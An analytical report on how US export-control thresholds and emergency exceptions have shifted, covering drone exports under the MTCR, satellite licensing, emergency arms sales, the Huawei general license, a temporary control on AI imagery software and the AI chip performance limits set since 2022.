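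That reading is sound for a single sale but harder to accept for a whole class of drones. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the 2020 policy overcame the presumption of denial for every slow drone before anyone had applied to buy one. A standing policy for some of the best-known large drones on the market is also hard to reconcile with approvals on "rare occasions". Ford answered that officials would still judge each sale on its merits, with no presumption of approval. They would also still refuse to export production technology for complete Category I drones, and would still notify other members before Category I transfers. The United States therefore kept most of the procedure but gave up the presumption that made refusal the normal result.

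Using speed as a second criterion has some logic, since faster vehicles are generally harder to shoot down, but the Congressional Research Service found the effect on the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons unclear. Ford's remedy for drones was to add another fixed parameter, although he argued that any standard based on technical parameters will age badly where technology changes fast. He said this was why his department was trying to define irresponsible conduct in cyberspace by its effects.

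### Chinese competition and the objections to the change

The official reasons were commercial and military. The MTCR binds only its members. China is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines. Ford said that when members refuse to sell low-risk drones, the market goes to the suppliers who care least about where drones end up. The White House said the old standard left allies with inferior equipment. R. Clarke Cooper, who ran the State Department's bureau for arms sales, cited growing demand as well as Chinese sales.

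This is an argument from foreign availability, but nobody applied anything like the four tests that BIS sets for dual-use items. Some evidence supported the argument. Press and expert reports named China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones, though an Emirati official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that his country did not produce or export any. The United States itself had exported such drones to France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime.

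*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports objections made at the time. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, expected little commercial gain. She said China and Israel already dominated the markets and buyers were turning to smaller drones that Category I had never covered. She also thought the decision would let other countries ignore the restraints. Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that the weapons would go to governments that abuse human rights. The United States had refused requests for its large drones from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose air strikes had killed civilians in Yemen.

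Two years earlier, Van Diepen had warned that loosening the limits on drones could set a precedent for ballistic missiles. Supporters of the change argued that large drones now do the work of manned aircraft and have little to do with nuclear weapons. But China was also using large numbers of ballistic missiles for conventional work, and Iran seemed to be following. If a conventional role is enough to take a drone out of Category I, an exporter can argue the same for a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead. Van Diepen thought members should weigh this precedent before making any change, though he did not claim it made every change wrong. In his view, the slow process of reaching consensus forced them to consider it.

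Some people who wanted to preserve the regime drew the opposite conclusion. Horowitz (2017), a political scientist who studies drones, proposed exempting them, as manned aircraft are. He argued that a regime that claims to control a technology and visibly fails loses authority over missiles too. His argument and Van Diepen's both depend on whether other governments will see an exemption for drones as a special case or as permission to make their own exceptions. Few such exceptions were publicly known by 2025, but this is weak evidence either way because governments seldom publish their reasoning on arms sales.

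### 2025: drones reviewed like fighter aircraft

President Biden loosened the policy further in a memorandum on January 3, 2025, less than three weeks before he left office. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), officials were to be more flexible in reviewing exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls. The memorandum kept the ban on exporting complete production facilities and the general policy against helping countries outside the MTCR acquire Category I military missiles.

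Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* compared the new memorandum with the policy in force since 1993, under which the United States refused all Category I exports to countries outside the regime. The memorandum apparently ended that blanket refusal. It offered some members American support even for their military missile programs. For countries outside the regime, it allowed support for some space rocket programs but still not for military missile programs. Space rockets and long-range ballistic missiles use much the same technology, and Western governments had opposed Iran's and North Korea's space launches for that reason. Van Diepen argued that once the United States treats the two differently for its friends, Russia or China can do the same for theirs.

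The second Trump administration went further on September 15, 2025. The State Department said it would review requests for drones case by case under its general policy on arms transfers, much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, which the missile regime does not cover. The 2020 policy had kept drones inside the regime and moved some of them to a less restrictive category. The new announcement included no speed limit. General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril were the manufacturers expected to benefit, according to Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025).

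The reasons for reinterpreting the limits had changed little. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who wanted the United States to be the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". In a September 3 note to congressional committees, the State Department also promised to decide sales more efficiently and said that controls had to keep up with technological change on the battlefield. The Washington Institute (2025), a research organization that works on the Middle East, supported the change on the same grounds, arguing that American restraint had let other suppliers expand their sales and influence across the Middle East and Africa.

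Reuters reported that the new interpretation would unlock the first expected sale, of more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia. This is odd, because the MQ-9 is one of the slow drones for which the United States had declared the presumption of denial overcome in 2020. Either Category II treatment was still too restrictive for Riyadh, or the obstacle had always been political, in which case the reinterpretation mainly gave officials a simpler way to announce a decision they had already made. Ukraine's experience suggests that the obstacle was politics and security rather than the categories. Washington had been neither selling nor donating large drones to Ukraine, which was at war and wanted them, because it feared that Russia would capture the technology.

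### Civil drones: the smaller numbers did move

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses civil drone exports, has meanwhile been changing its thresholds publicly. Its January 2026 interim rule eased exports of some short-flight drones and crop sprayers. The rule took effect a day before it appeared in the Federal Register, and comments came afterwards. BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) cited broad foreign availability as the justification and estimated that the change would save exporters only 30 license applications a year.

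A final rule in August went much further. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS raised the endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped wind-gust tolerance as a criterion. A civil drone that flies for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometers can now go to most countries without a license, unless it carries sensitive equipment. BIS kept stricter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation instruments because a buyer could otherwise order a cheap drone and remove the expensive equipment.

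Neither rule changes the missile threshold of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometer range. Drones below that threshold became eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception when exported to close partners, even if they can fly more than 300 kilometers, but drones that meet both parts of it did not. BIS can change its own endurance limit in a few months, but 35 governments share the missile threshold, which is a good reason to reinterpret it rather than change it.

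China has also been revising its limits. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that new Chinese rules, in force from November 18, tighten controls on some higher-risk drone items and simplify exports of others that have become common in civilian use. This is some evidence against the American view that China sells without restraint, although published rules give little indication of which sales Beijing will approve.

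### Satellites: waivers, then a change of list

Communications satellites have little use as weapons. The worry about exporting one to China was that engineers who made its launch rocket more reliable could apply the same lessons to ballistic missiles.

President Reagan agreed in 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended such exports but allowed the President to waive the suspension in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton repeatedly waived it, satellite by satellite, so exports continued for most of a decade while the ban remained law. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003) lists the waivers in a table.

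In 1996 Clinton also moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to Commerce. Critics thought this had relaxed the controls and the monitoring of launches, and they cited the cases of two companies as evidence. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral Space and Communications crashed just after liftoff. Loral led an outside review of the accident, and the review's findings reached the Chinese without a license. Hughes Electronics had helped analyze failed launches in 1992 and 1995, and a Commerce official had cleared the release of its 1995 findings.

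The public learned of this in April 1998. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* recounts that the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation of both companies, and that a classified Pentagon analysis had concluded the help harmed national security. Two months earlier, Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for launch in China. Both cases ended in civil settlements. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million, including money for better compliance, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

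In October 1998, before the investigations had finished, Congress passed a law that returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 15, 1999. A House committee under Christopher Cox, set up to examine technology transfers to China, completed its classified report on January 3, 1999. It released a public version of 871 pages, with 38 recommendations, in May, after the change had taken effect.

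The law moved satellites to the munitions list without changing any technical limit, and the move affected every buyer. The misconduct had involved advice to Chinese rocket engineers, but a satellite for a British or Canadian operator now needed a munitions license too, and the ITAR's limits on resale applied to foreign satellites built with American parts. Congress had also taken the choice of list away from the President, so no later administration could correct this alone.

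In a 2012 report to Congress, the Defense and State Departments asked for that power back. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Star Fighters*, they also asked for the Pentagon to have authority to monitor particular exports that risked improper transfers. Congress agreed in a defense act signed in January 2013, but barred exports of satellites taken off the munitions list to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. In 2014 the administration moved most commercial communications satellites, and less capable imaging satellites, to 9A515, a new entry on the Commerce Department's control list. The most capable satellites and the purely military ones stayed on the munitions list.

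### Did the 1999 change cost American firms their market?

Satellite makers have long blamed export controls for the loss of American market share. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent a few years later. The timing fits, but the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001 also cut orders in those years, and European manufacturers had become good competitors. Customers order only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change the shares substantially.

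The best-known evidence of lost sales is the "ITAR-free" satellite. The French manufacturer Alcatel, and later its successor Thales Alenia Space, built satellites without American parts on the munitions list, and China launched some of them. These sales show that foreign firms designed around American law, but not that the change of list caused the lost sales, because American satellites could not have gone to China anyway. The Congressional Research Service notes that sanctions had blocked satellite exports to China since September 2001, and the Tiananmen law would have required a waiver whichever department licensed the exports.

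A fair test would look at sales to allied customers, where the move to the munitions list was the main new obstacle. Manufacturers complained of delays in those sales, and some foreign buyers asked for designs without American parts, so American firms probably lost some business because of the change. The fall in market share doesn't show how much, because nobody knows what the share would have been under Commerce licensing. The size of the security benefit is also unknown. The controls stopped American companies from helping with Chinese launches, but China's rockets became reliable anyway.

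### Satellite images: a limit tied to the market

The United States also controls what private satellites may photograph. A 1992 law gave this job to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA issues the license to operate a satellite, but in practice the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies supplied many of the conditions, including limits on how detailed the images a company sold could be.

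Resolution means the width of ground that one pixel covers. For years the limit for ordinary customers was 0.5 meters, and companies whose satellites could see more had to blur their images before selling them. In June 2014, after a request from the operator DigitalGlobe, the government agreed to lower the limit to 0.25 meters, starting six months after the company's next satellite began operating. Halving the width quadruples the number of pixels, so a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide takes up about 130 pixels instead of about 32. The added detail can show what kind of vehicle it is, rather than only that a vehicle is there.

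A rule of 2020 replaced this bargaining with three tiers, which depend on what else is for sale:

- Tier 1 is for satellites whose images are substantially the same as those available from foreign companies. They face the fewest conditions.
- Tier 2 is for satellites that only other American licensees can match. The government can order these companies to limit their operations for a time, for example during a military crisis.
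- Tier 3 is for satellites with no match anywhere. NOAA may add special conditions at the Defense or State Department's request, but these are temporary and normally run out within three years.

An unchanged satellite can drop to a lower tier because a foreign competitor has launched a better one, so no one has to renegotiate a numerical limit each time the market changes. The most permissive foreign supplier also strongly influences what American companies may sell, even where the images would still be useful to an enemy.

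In August 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 conditions from existing Tier 3 licenses. Some had restricted how detailed radar images could be, and others had limited where or when companies could use certain methods.

An older rule on images of Israel also relied on foreign supply, but its limit fell behind the market. Under the 1996 Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, American companies may not sell images of Israel that are more detailed than those available commercially elsewhere. NOAA read this as a limit of 2 meters until 2020, when it lowered the limit to 0.4 meters. By then, foreign companies had been selling images finer than a meter for years. The law had always let the limit follow the market, but NOAA had to review the market and publish a new limit before any company could use it.

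## What do governments do when they say there is no time?

American law has several procedures for acting faster than ordinary licensing allows. Some let officials approve an export without waiting for a review, and others let them restrict one before a permanent rule is ready. The procedures differ in who may declare the matter urgent, what that person must show, when the measure ends, and who checks the claim afterwards. The fullest public record concerns arms sales, which fall under the munitions rules but still show how officials use emergency powers.

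### The emergency clause for arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act gives Congress a chance to examine large arms sales before they go ahead. For most countries, the President must formally notify Congress and then wait 30 days before any sale of at least $14 million in major defense equipment, or $50 million in other defense articles and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the thresholds are higher and the wait is 15 days.

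The State Department begins an informal review by telling the two foreign affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. A member with serious concerns can place a hold on the sale, which the department generally respects, although no law requires it to. In September 2026, for example, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said he would block a $2.8 billion sale of heavy bombs to Israel. ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) reported that he doubted Israel would use them in line with US and international law.

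Congress can also prohibit a sale by joint resolution, but the President can veto it, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. The review can still change what a buyer gets. In 1986 both houses voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but took the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles out of the package, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

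The emergency clause removes the waiting period if the President, or the Secretary of State acting for him, certifies that an emergency requires the sale in the national security interest. According to the text of the act on GovInfo, the certification must include a detailed justification that describes the circumstances "which necessitate the immediate issuance of the letter of offer". A letter of offer is the document by which the US government offers weapons to a foreign government. The act doesn't define an emergency or set a date by which the weapons must arrive.

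### The Gulf sales of May 2019

On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the clause for 22 transactions with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of them, six of those for more than a year. They objected mainly to the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen, which had killed many civilians, some of them probably with American guided bombs. Pompeo cited threats from Iran and told Congress that the situation "requires an accelerated delivery of certain capabilities" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East*).

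The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that Pompeo had met the act's requirements. The inspectors confirmed that the certification, the justification and the notices to Congress contained what the law requires. They did not consider whether there was an emergency, because the act does not define the term and gives the Secretary wide discretion.

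The timeline makes the claim of urgency harder to accept. The department was considering an emergency certification from early April, about seven weeks before Pompeo signed it. If it had sent Congress formal notice then, the 30-day review period would have ended in early May. Officials told the inspectors that threats from Iran had increased around the date of the decision, which may explain why they acted when they did. But they also said they believed congressional review was hindering arms exports, a problem much older than the threats in May.

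The State Department issued all 13 export licenses for the commercial sales by June 2019, but the eight government-to-government sales moved more slowly. By November, six months after Pompeo had certified that the offers could not wait, the Defense Department had issued six of the eight letters of offer. Foreign governments had signed three and rejected one. The State Department blacked out most of the delivery figures in the public version of the inspectors' report, but the Press Herald published some of them. Four of the 22 transfers had been delivered when inspectors reviewed them in late 2019, and five were not due to begin until 2020 or later.

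The department replied that the most critical commercial deliveries had followed almost immediately. It added that the certification was "perhaps the most major 'deliverable'", because it had shown US resolve to allies and adversaries. Guided bombs were among the first items to arrive, so haste made a difference for some of the weapons. But showing resolve is a different justification from the faster delivery that Pompeo had described to Congress, and it could apply to almost any sale to an ally.

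The emergency also left less time to assess harm. The inspectors found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the guided bombs, or taken full measures to reduce it. The department disagreed and said it had done the checks that law and policy required. The inspectors put the details and their only recommendation in a classified annex, and the department withheld much of it from Congress.

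The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transactions in June, and the House passed three of them on July 17, after the department had issued the licenses. President Trump vetoed the three, and the Senate failed to override him. He would presumably have vetoed them under the ordinary procedure too. The emergency clause changed the order of events, so that Congress voted after the department issued the licenses instead of before.

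The department could also get around the holds without declaring an emergency. Between January 2017 and late 2019, it approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that were too small to require notice to Congress. CNN (2020) reported that their estimated total value was $11.2 billion, an average of about $2.7 million each, far below the $14 million threshold. A threshold based on the value of each transaction does little to limit the total. Some of the transfers were components of guided bombs, which Congress was holding up in larger sales. The inspectors found nothing illegal, and the department responded that it had never matched its approvals of smaller sales to informal holds on larger ones.

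### From rare exception to regular use

The Inspector General's office counted three uses of the emergency clause before May 2019, for North Yemen in 1979 and Saudi Arabia in 1984 and 1990. From May 2019 to May 2026, Secretaries of State used it on at least ten dates.

Two of those were in December 2023, during Israel's war in Gaza. Secretary Antony Blinken approved tank ammunition on December 8 and artillery shells with related equipment on December 29. PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) described such decisions as rare but not unprecedented. Because Israel is in the 15-day group, the clause saved at most 15 days of formal review each time, plus whatever the informal review would have taken. The second sale was still open in February 2025, a little over 13 months after Blinken declared the emergency, when the Trump administration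 told Congress it would send Israel another 10,000 artillery shells under the same case.

Later that month, Secretary Marco Rubio declared an emergency to sell Israel bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits. He used the clause again on March 6, 2026, to sell Israel more bombs after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and less than two weeks later for sales to the Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, put these sales at more than $23 billion in 11 packages, some of which the administration had never formally submitted to Congress.

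Rubio said Iran was attacking the buyers at the time. That is a stronger case for an emergency than the one in 2019, at least for air defense missiles that the buyers could use at once. The same emergency finding also covered the Emirates' long-range radar, where the case is weaker because such equipment usually takes years to build.

In May 2026 the administration used the clause again, for sales of more than $8.6 billion to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the Emirates. Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6bn* noted that a fragile ceasefire with Iran had been in effect for more than three weeks. Nearly half of the total, $4.01 billion, was to replenish Qatar's Patriot air defenses. A government might reasonably want to restock before fighting resumes, but by that reasoning the emergency lasts until the stocks are full, and the act has no provision for ending it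 sooner.

### Ukraine: faster licenses and weapons from stock

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States used the emergency clause to speed up exports. Secretary of State Antony Blinken invoked it for ammunition in April 2022, for HAWK air defense missile support in April 2024, and for three HIMARS rocket launchers in May 2024.

Licensing offices also moved Ukrainian cases to the front of the queue. The Florida gunmaker KelTec had about 400 rifles ready for a customer in Odesa whom it could no longer reach, and it decided to donate them to Ukraine's defense. It got its federal export license in four days, though the process often takes months. No official had to declare an emergency or change a threshold, and the license requirement remained. Moving cases up the queue poses the least risk to the control, provided that officials still do the same checks. Other applicants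 wait longer, however, if the agency has no extra staff.

Most of the early American weapons for Ukraine came from the military's own stocks, under a power called presidential drawdown. To use it, the President must report to Congress that an unforeseen emergency requires immediate military aid that other laws cannot provide. The test is similar to the one for emergency sales, but drawdown has an annual spending cap, normally $100 million, which Congress raised to $11 billion for fiscal 2022. Between August 2021 and January 2025, President Biden approved 55 drawdowns for Ukraine, worth about $31.7 billion.

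The cap meant that the administration had to return to Congress for more authority, which the emergency clause does not require. How much it could send under the cap depended on how officials valued the equipment. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had overvalued its shipments by $6.2 billion because it had counted the cost of replacements instead of the lower value of the used equipment. It could therefore send $6.2 billion more without a new vote, much as a change in the formula for computer speed had raised the limit for computers.

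### Huawei's ninety days

In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, to the Entity List. American firms then needed a license to supply it, even with software updates for equipment already in use. Within days BIS issued a temporary general license, which anyone could use without applying, for work such as maintaining existing networks and phones. The license was to last 90 days, until August 19, 2019, to give customers time to make other arrangements.

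BIS extended the license five times, moving its end date to November 18, 2019, and then to February 16, April 1, May 15 and August 13, 2020. The license lasted 451 days, about five times its original term.

Commerce extended the license each time because small carriers in rural America had built networks with Huawei equipment that they could not replace in a few months, and it did not want their customers to lose service. But that was already true in May 2019. Ninety days was a reasonable time to find out how many networks depended on Huawei, but far too short to replace the equipment. BIS could extend the license by publishing a notice, without another department's agreement or a plan for ending the dependence.

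When BIS extended the license in May 2020, it warned companies to prepare for the license to end. It let the license expire that August, but kept a narrow, permanent permission for security research on existing networks. The first deadline was a poor guide to when the license would end, and a carrier that had rushed to meet it would have paid for new equipment a year before it had to.

### A quick control on AI software

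BIS can also quickly restrict an unlisted item through the temporary 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the kind of item; software, for example, goes under 0D521. Law360, a legal news service, described the series as a way to impose "relatively quick controls" on items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

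BIS used it for AI software on January 6, 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs that train a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. To fall under the control, a program had to do all of the following:

- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
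- adjust the examples of the object for differences in scale, color and rotation;
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images, on the examples;
- use the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images.

An intelligence agency could use such a program to count tanks at a base, and a city could use it to count houses. The definition listed features that described a particular way of doing the job, and it set no numerical threshold for measures such as accuracy or images per hour. This made the control easy to apply, because an exporter could check the list without running a test. It also left an obvious way around the control, because a program that did the same work without a graphical interface would have fallen outside the definition, however capable it was.

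Before Commerce could impose the control, the Defense and State Departments had to agree that the software might provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justified a control. Exporters then needed a license for every country except Canada, and BIS reviewed applications case by case. The only license exception was for certain exports by or to the US government. The control took effect on the day of publication, and the public had until March 6 to comment. The law firm Paul Hastings (2020) pointed out that BIS had allowed no wind-down period and that the requirement also applied to foreign nationals. A company could therefore need a license to show its source code to a foreign engineer on its staff.

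A control under the 0Y521 category lasts one year. The item then drops into the residual class, EAR99, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives it a permanent entry or extends the term. According to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), BIS may extend the term twice, for a year each time, but only if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international group. Any longer extension requires a finding by the head of BIS, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, that it serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension.

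The United States proposed the software control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022. At the second extension, Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that BIS was preparing to make the control permanent. But BIS now records that the United States did not obtain consensus at Wassenaar and that the control expired in January 2023.

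The expired entry is still in the regulations. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* (2026), checked in June 2026, lists the software with its end date of January 6, 2023. The entry next to it, for an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, expired in 2016. An exporter who overlooks the date column could apply for a license that is no longer required.

It's hard to say whether the three years of control did any good, because BIS has not published how many licenses it granted or refused for the software, or whether foreign militaries used comparable programs from elsewhere. A single Wassenaar member can block consensus for commercial or political reasons, so BIS's failure to win agreement abroad doesn't show that the software was harmless. But without that agreement, a longer American control would have restricted American firms while suppliers in other member countries remained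 free to sell.

### Which safeguards worked

| Measure | Who decides | What they must find | When it ends | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency arms sale | President or Secretary of State | An emergency, which the law does not define | No fixed date | Some weapons arrived quickly; some offers were still unissued after six months |
| Drawdown for Ukraine | President | An unforeseen emergency that other laws cannot meet | When the year's cap is used up | Congress raised the cap; a new valuation stretched it by $6.2 billion |
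| Faster licenses for Ukraine | Licensing officials | Nothing beyond the usual license criteria | When officials change their priorities | A rifle maker got a license in four days |
| Huawei general license | BIS | No separate emergency finding | After 90 days, unless BIS extends it | Five extensions; 451 days in all |
| 0Y521 control on imagery software | Commerce, with Defense and State | A possible military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason | After one year, or up to three if the US seeks agreement abroad | Expired after three years without agreement abroad |

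An expiry date worked best when officials needed something from outside their own office to extend it. BIS had to take the software control to Wassenaar before extending it even once. The Under Secretary would have had to make and publish a finding of national interest to extend it past three years, and the control would expire if BIS did nothing. BIS could extend the Huawei general license just by deciding that more time would be useful, and it did so five times. The comparison is imperfect because far more people depended on Huawei's networks than on one kind of imagery software, and letting the license lapse early would have done visible damage.

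Requiring a justification was a weaker check. Pompeo gave one in 2019, and the inspectors found it complete, but they had no definition of an emergency to judge it by. Their figures on licenses, letters of offer and deliveries were more useful because anyone could compare them with his claim about speed. Those figures came out in August 2020, nearly 15 months after the certification, and some became public only because journalists saw passages the department had redacted.

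Holds in Congress delayed several of the Gulf sales for more than a year, until Pompeo bypassed them. Congress could still have passed a law to stop any weapons not yet delivered, but it would have needed two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. Slow deliveries gave Congress longer to act, and they also weakened the case for an emergency.

These safeguards are strongest where a mistake is easiest to undo. Putting a temporary license requirement on imagery software took three departments, even though BIS could have withdrawn the requirement at any time. Under the emergency clause, one Secretary can release bombs for export, and no one can recall them after delivery. This is partly because Congress wrote the clause for wars, while BIS designed 0Y521 for products. Some quick restrictions have weaker safeguards. An "is informed" letter, which BIS later used for AI chips and for an Anthropic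 model, can bind a company without any published rule.

The 2019 record suggests adding a deadline to the emergency clause. An emergency approval could lapse if the government did not issue the license or letter of offer within, say, 60 days. All of the commercial licenses in the Gulf package would have met that deadline, but at least two of the government-to-government sales would have missed it and gone back to Congress for ordinary review.

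## How have the thresholds for AI chips moved since 2022?

The main US limit on AI chips is still 4,800, the number BIS chose in October 2022, but most of the rules around it have changed. BIS has replaced the test that went with the limit, used a letter to control a chip that fell below it, and allowed case-by-case licensing of exports to China for some chips rated at more than four times the limit. Since November 2026, BIS has also counted the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

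### The first letters and the first limit

The controls began on August 26, 2022, when the government sent Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a letter requiring a license to export its A100 and H100 to China and Russia. Both chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia warned investors that $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk. Its rival AMD received a similar letter.

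BIS issued a general rule six weeks later, on October 7. A chip now needed a license for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and if its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more. The A100 rated 4,992 and had links of 600 GB/s, so BIS had in effect set the limit just below a product already on sale.

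The rule's stated aim was to slow China's military modernization and surveillance. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why the rule also covered civilian buyers. China shares commercial AI technology with its armed forces under its policy of "military-civil fusion", so restricting sales to military customers alone would have had little effect.

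The second test covered link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave chips waiting. But a chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so a designer could avoid the requirement by keeping it below one threshold. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed, cut its links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

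CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that when BIS wrote the 2022 rule, it underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many slower chips and relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale.

### TPP and performance density

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and gave the first test a new name and a fuller definition. Total processing performance (TPP) is

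TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets usually count both already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised operations by the bit length and take the highest result. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but these don't count.

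The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, so the TPP at 8 bits is almost the same. The table calculates TPP for seven chips from their makers' specifications and applies the 2022 limits to all of them, including chips that came later.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | License for China under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? | Within January 2026 limits for case-by-case review? |
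|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | No, slower links | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

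A limit on TPP alone would have left another gap, because a designer could divide a powerful chip into several small ones and sell them together. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip came under the strictest control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,956 but the same density, so it would still need a license.

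BIS set a second band below this level, for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China under a new license exception if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both bands. It was as large as the H100, but Nvidia had disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. Its TPP of 2,368 was below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2. Nvidia could give it 900 GB/s links, faster than the A100's, because BIS no longer tested link speed.

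In the 2023 rule, BIS also answered complaints that it had acted too hastily in 2022. Companies had asked for consultation and more time to prepare. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It contrasted the 2022 controls with the Obama-era reforms, when it could publish proposals first because the items were already controlled.

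The stockpiling argument is a good one, because hardware delivered before a control begins keeps working afterward. But haste contributed to a gap in the 2022 rule that stayed open for a year, even though BIS had consulted its technical advisers beforehand. A longer public consultation might have exposed the weakness of the link test, though the companies best placed to notice it had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

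BIS set most of the 2023 rule to take effect after 30 days. Six days after the rule's release, the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. Nvidia, the largest seller, therefore lost most of the notice period that other companies kept.

### The H20 stopped and released

The Biden administration kept adding to the controls until it left office. In December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips use. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule and, a day later, a rule on due diligence for the factories that make and package chips. Under the second rule, a factory had to presume that an advanced processor exceeded the limits unless it could show otherwise, for instance because an approved company had designed the chip. A Chinese customer's own statement that its chip was below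 the limits was no longer enough.

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that exports of the H20 to China, which none of these rules had stopped, now needed a license. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

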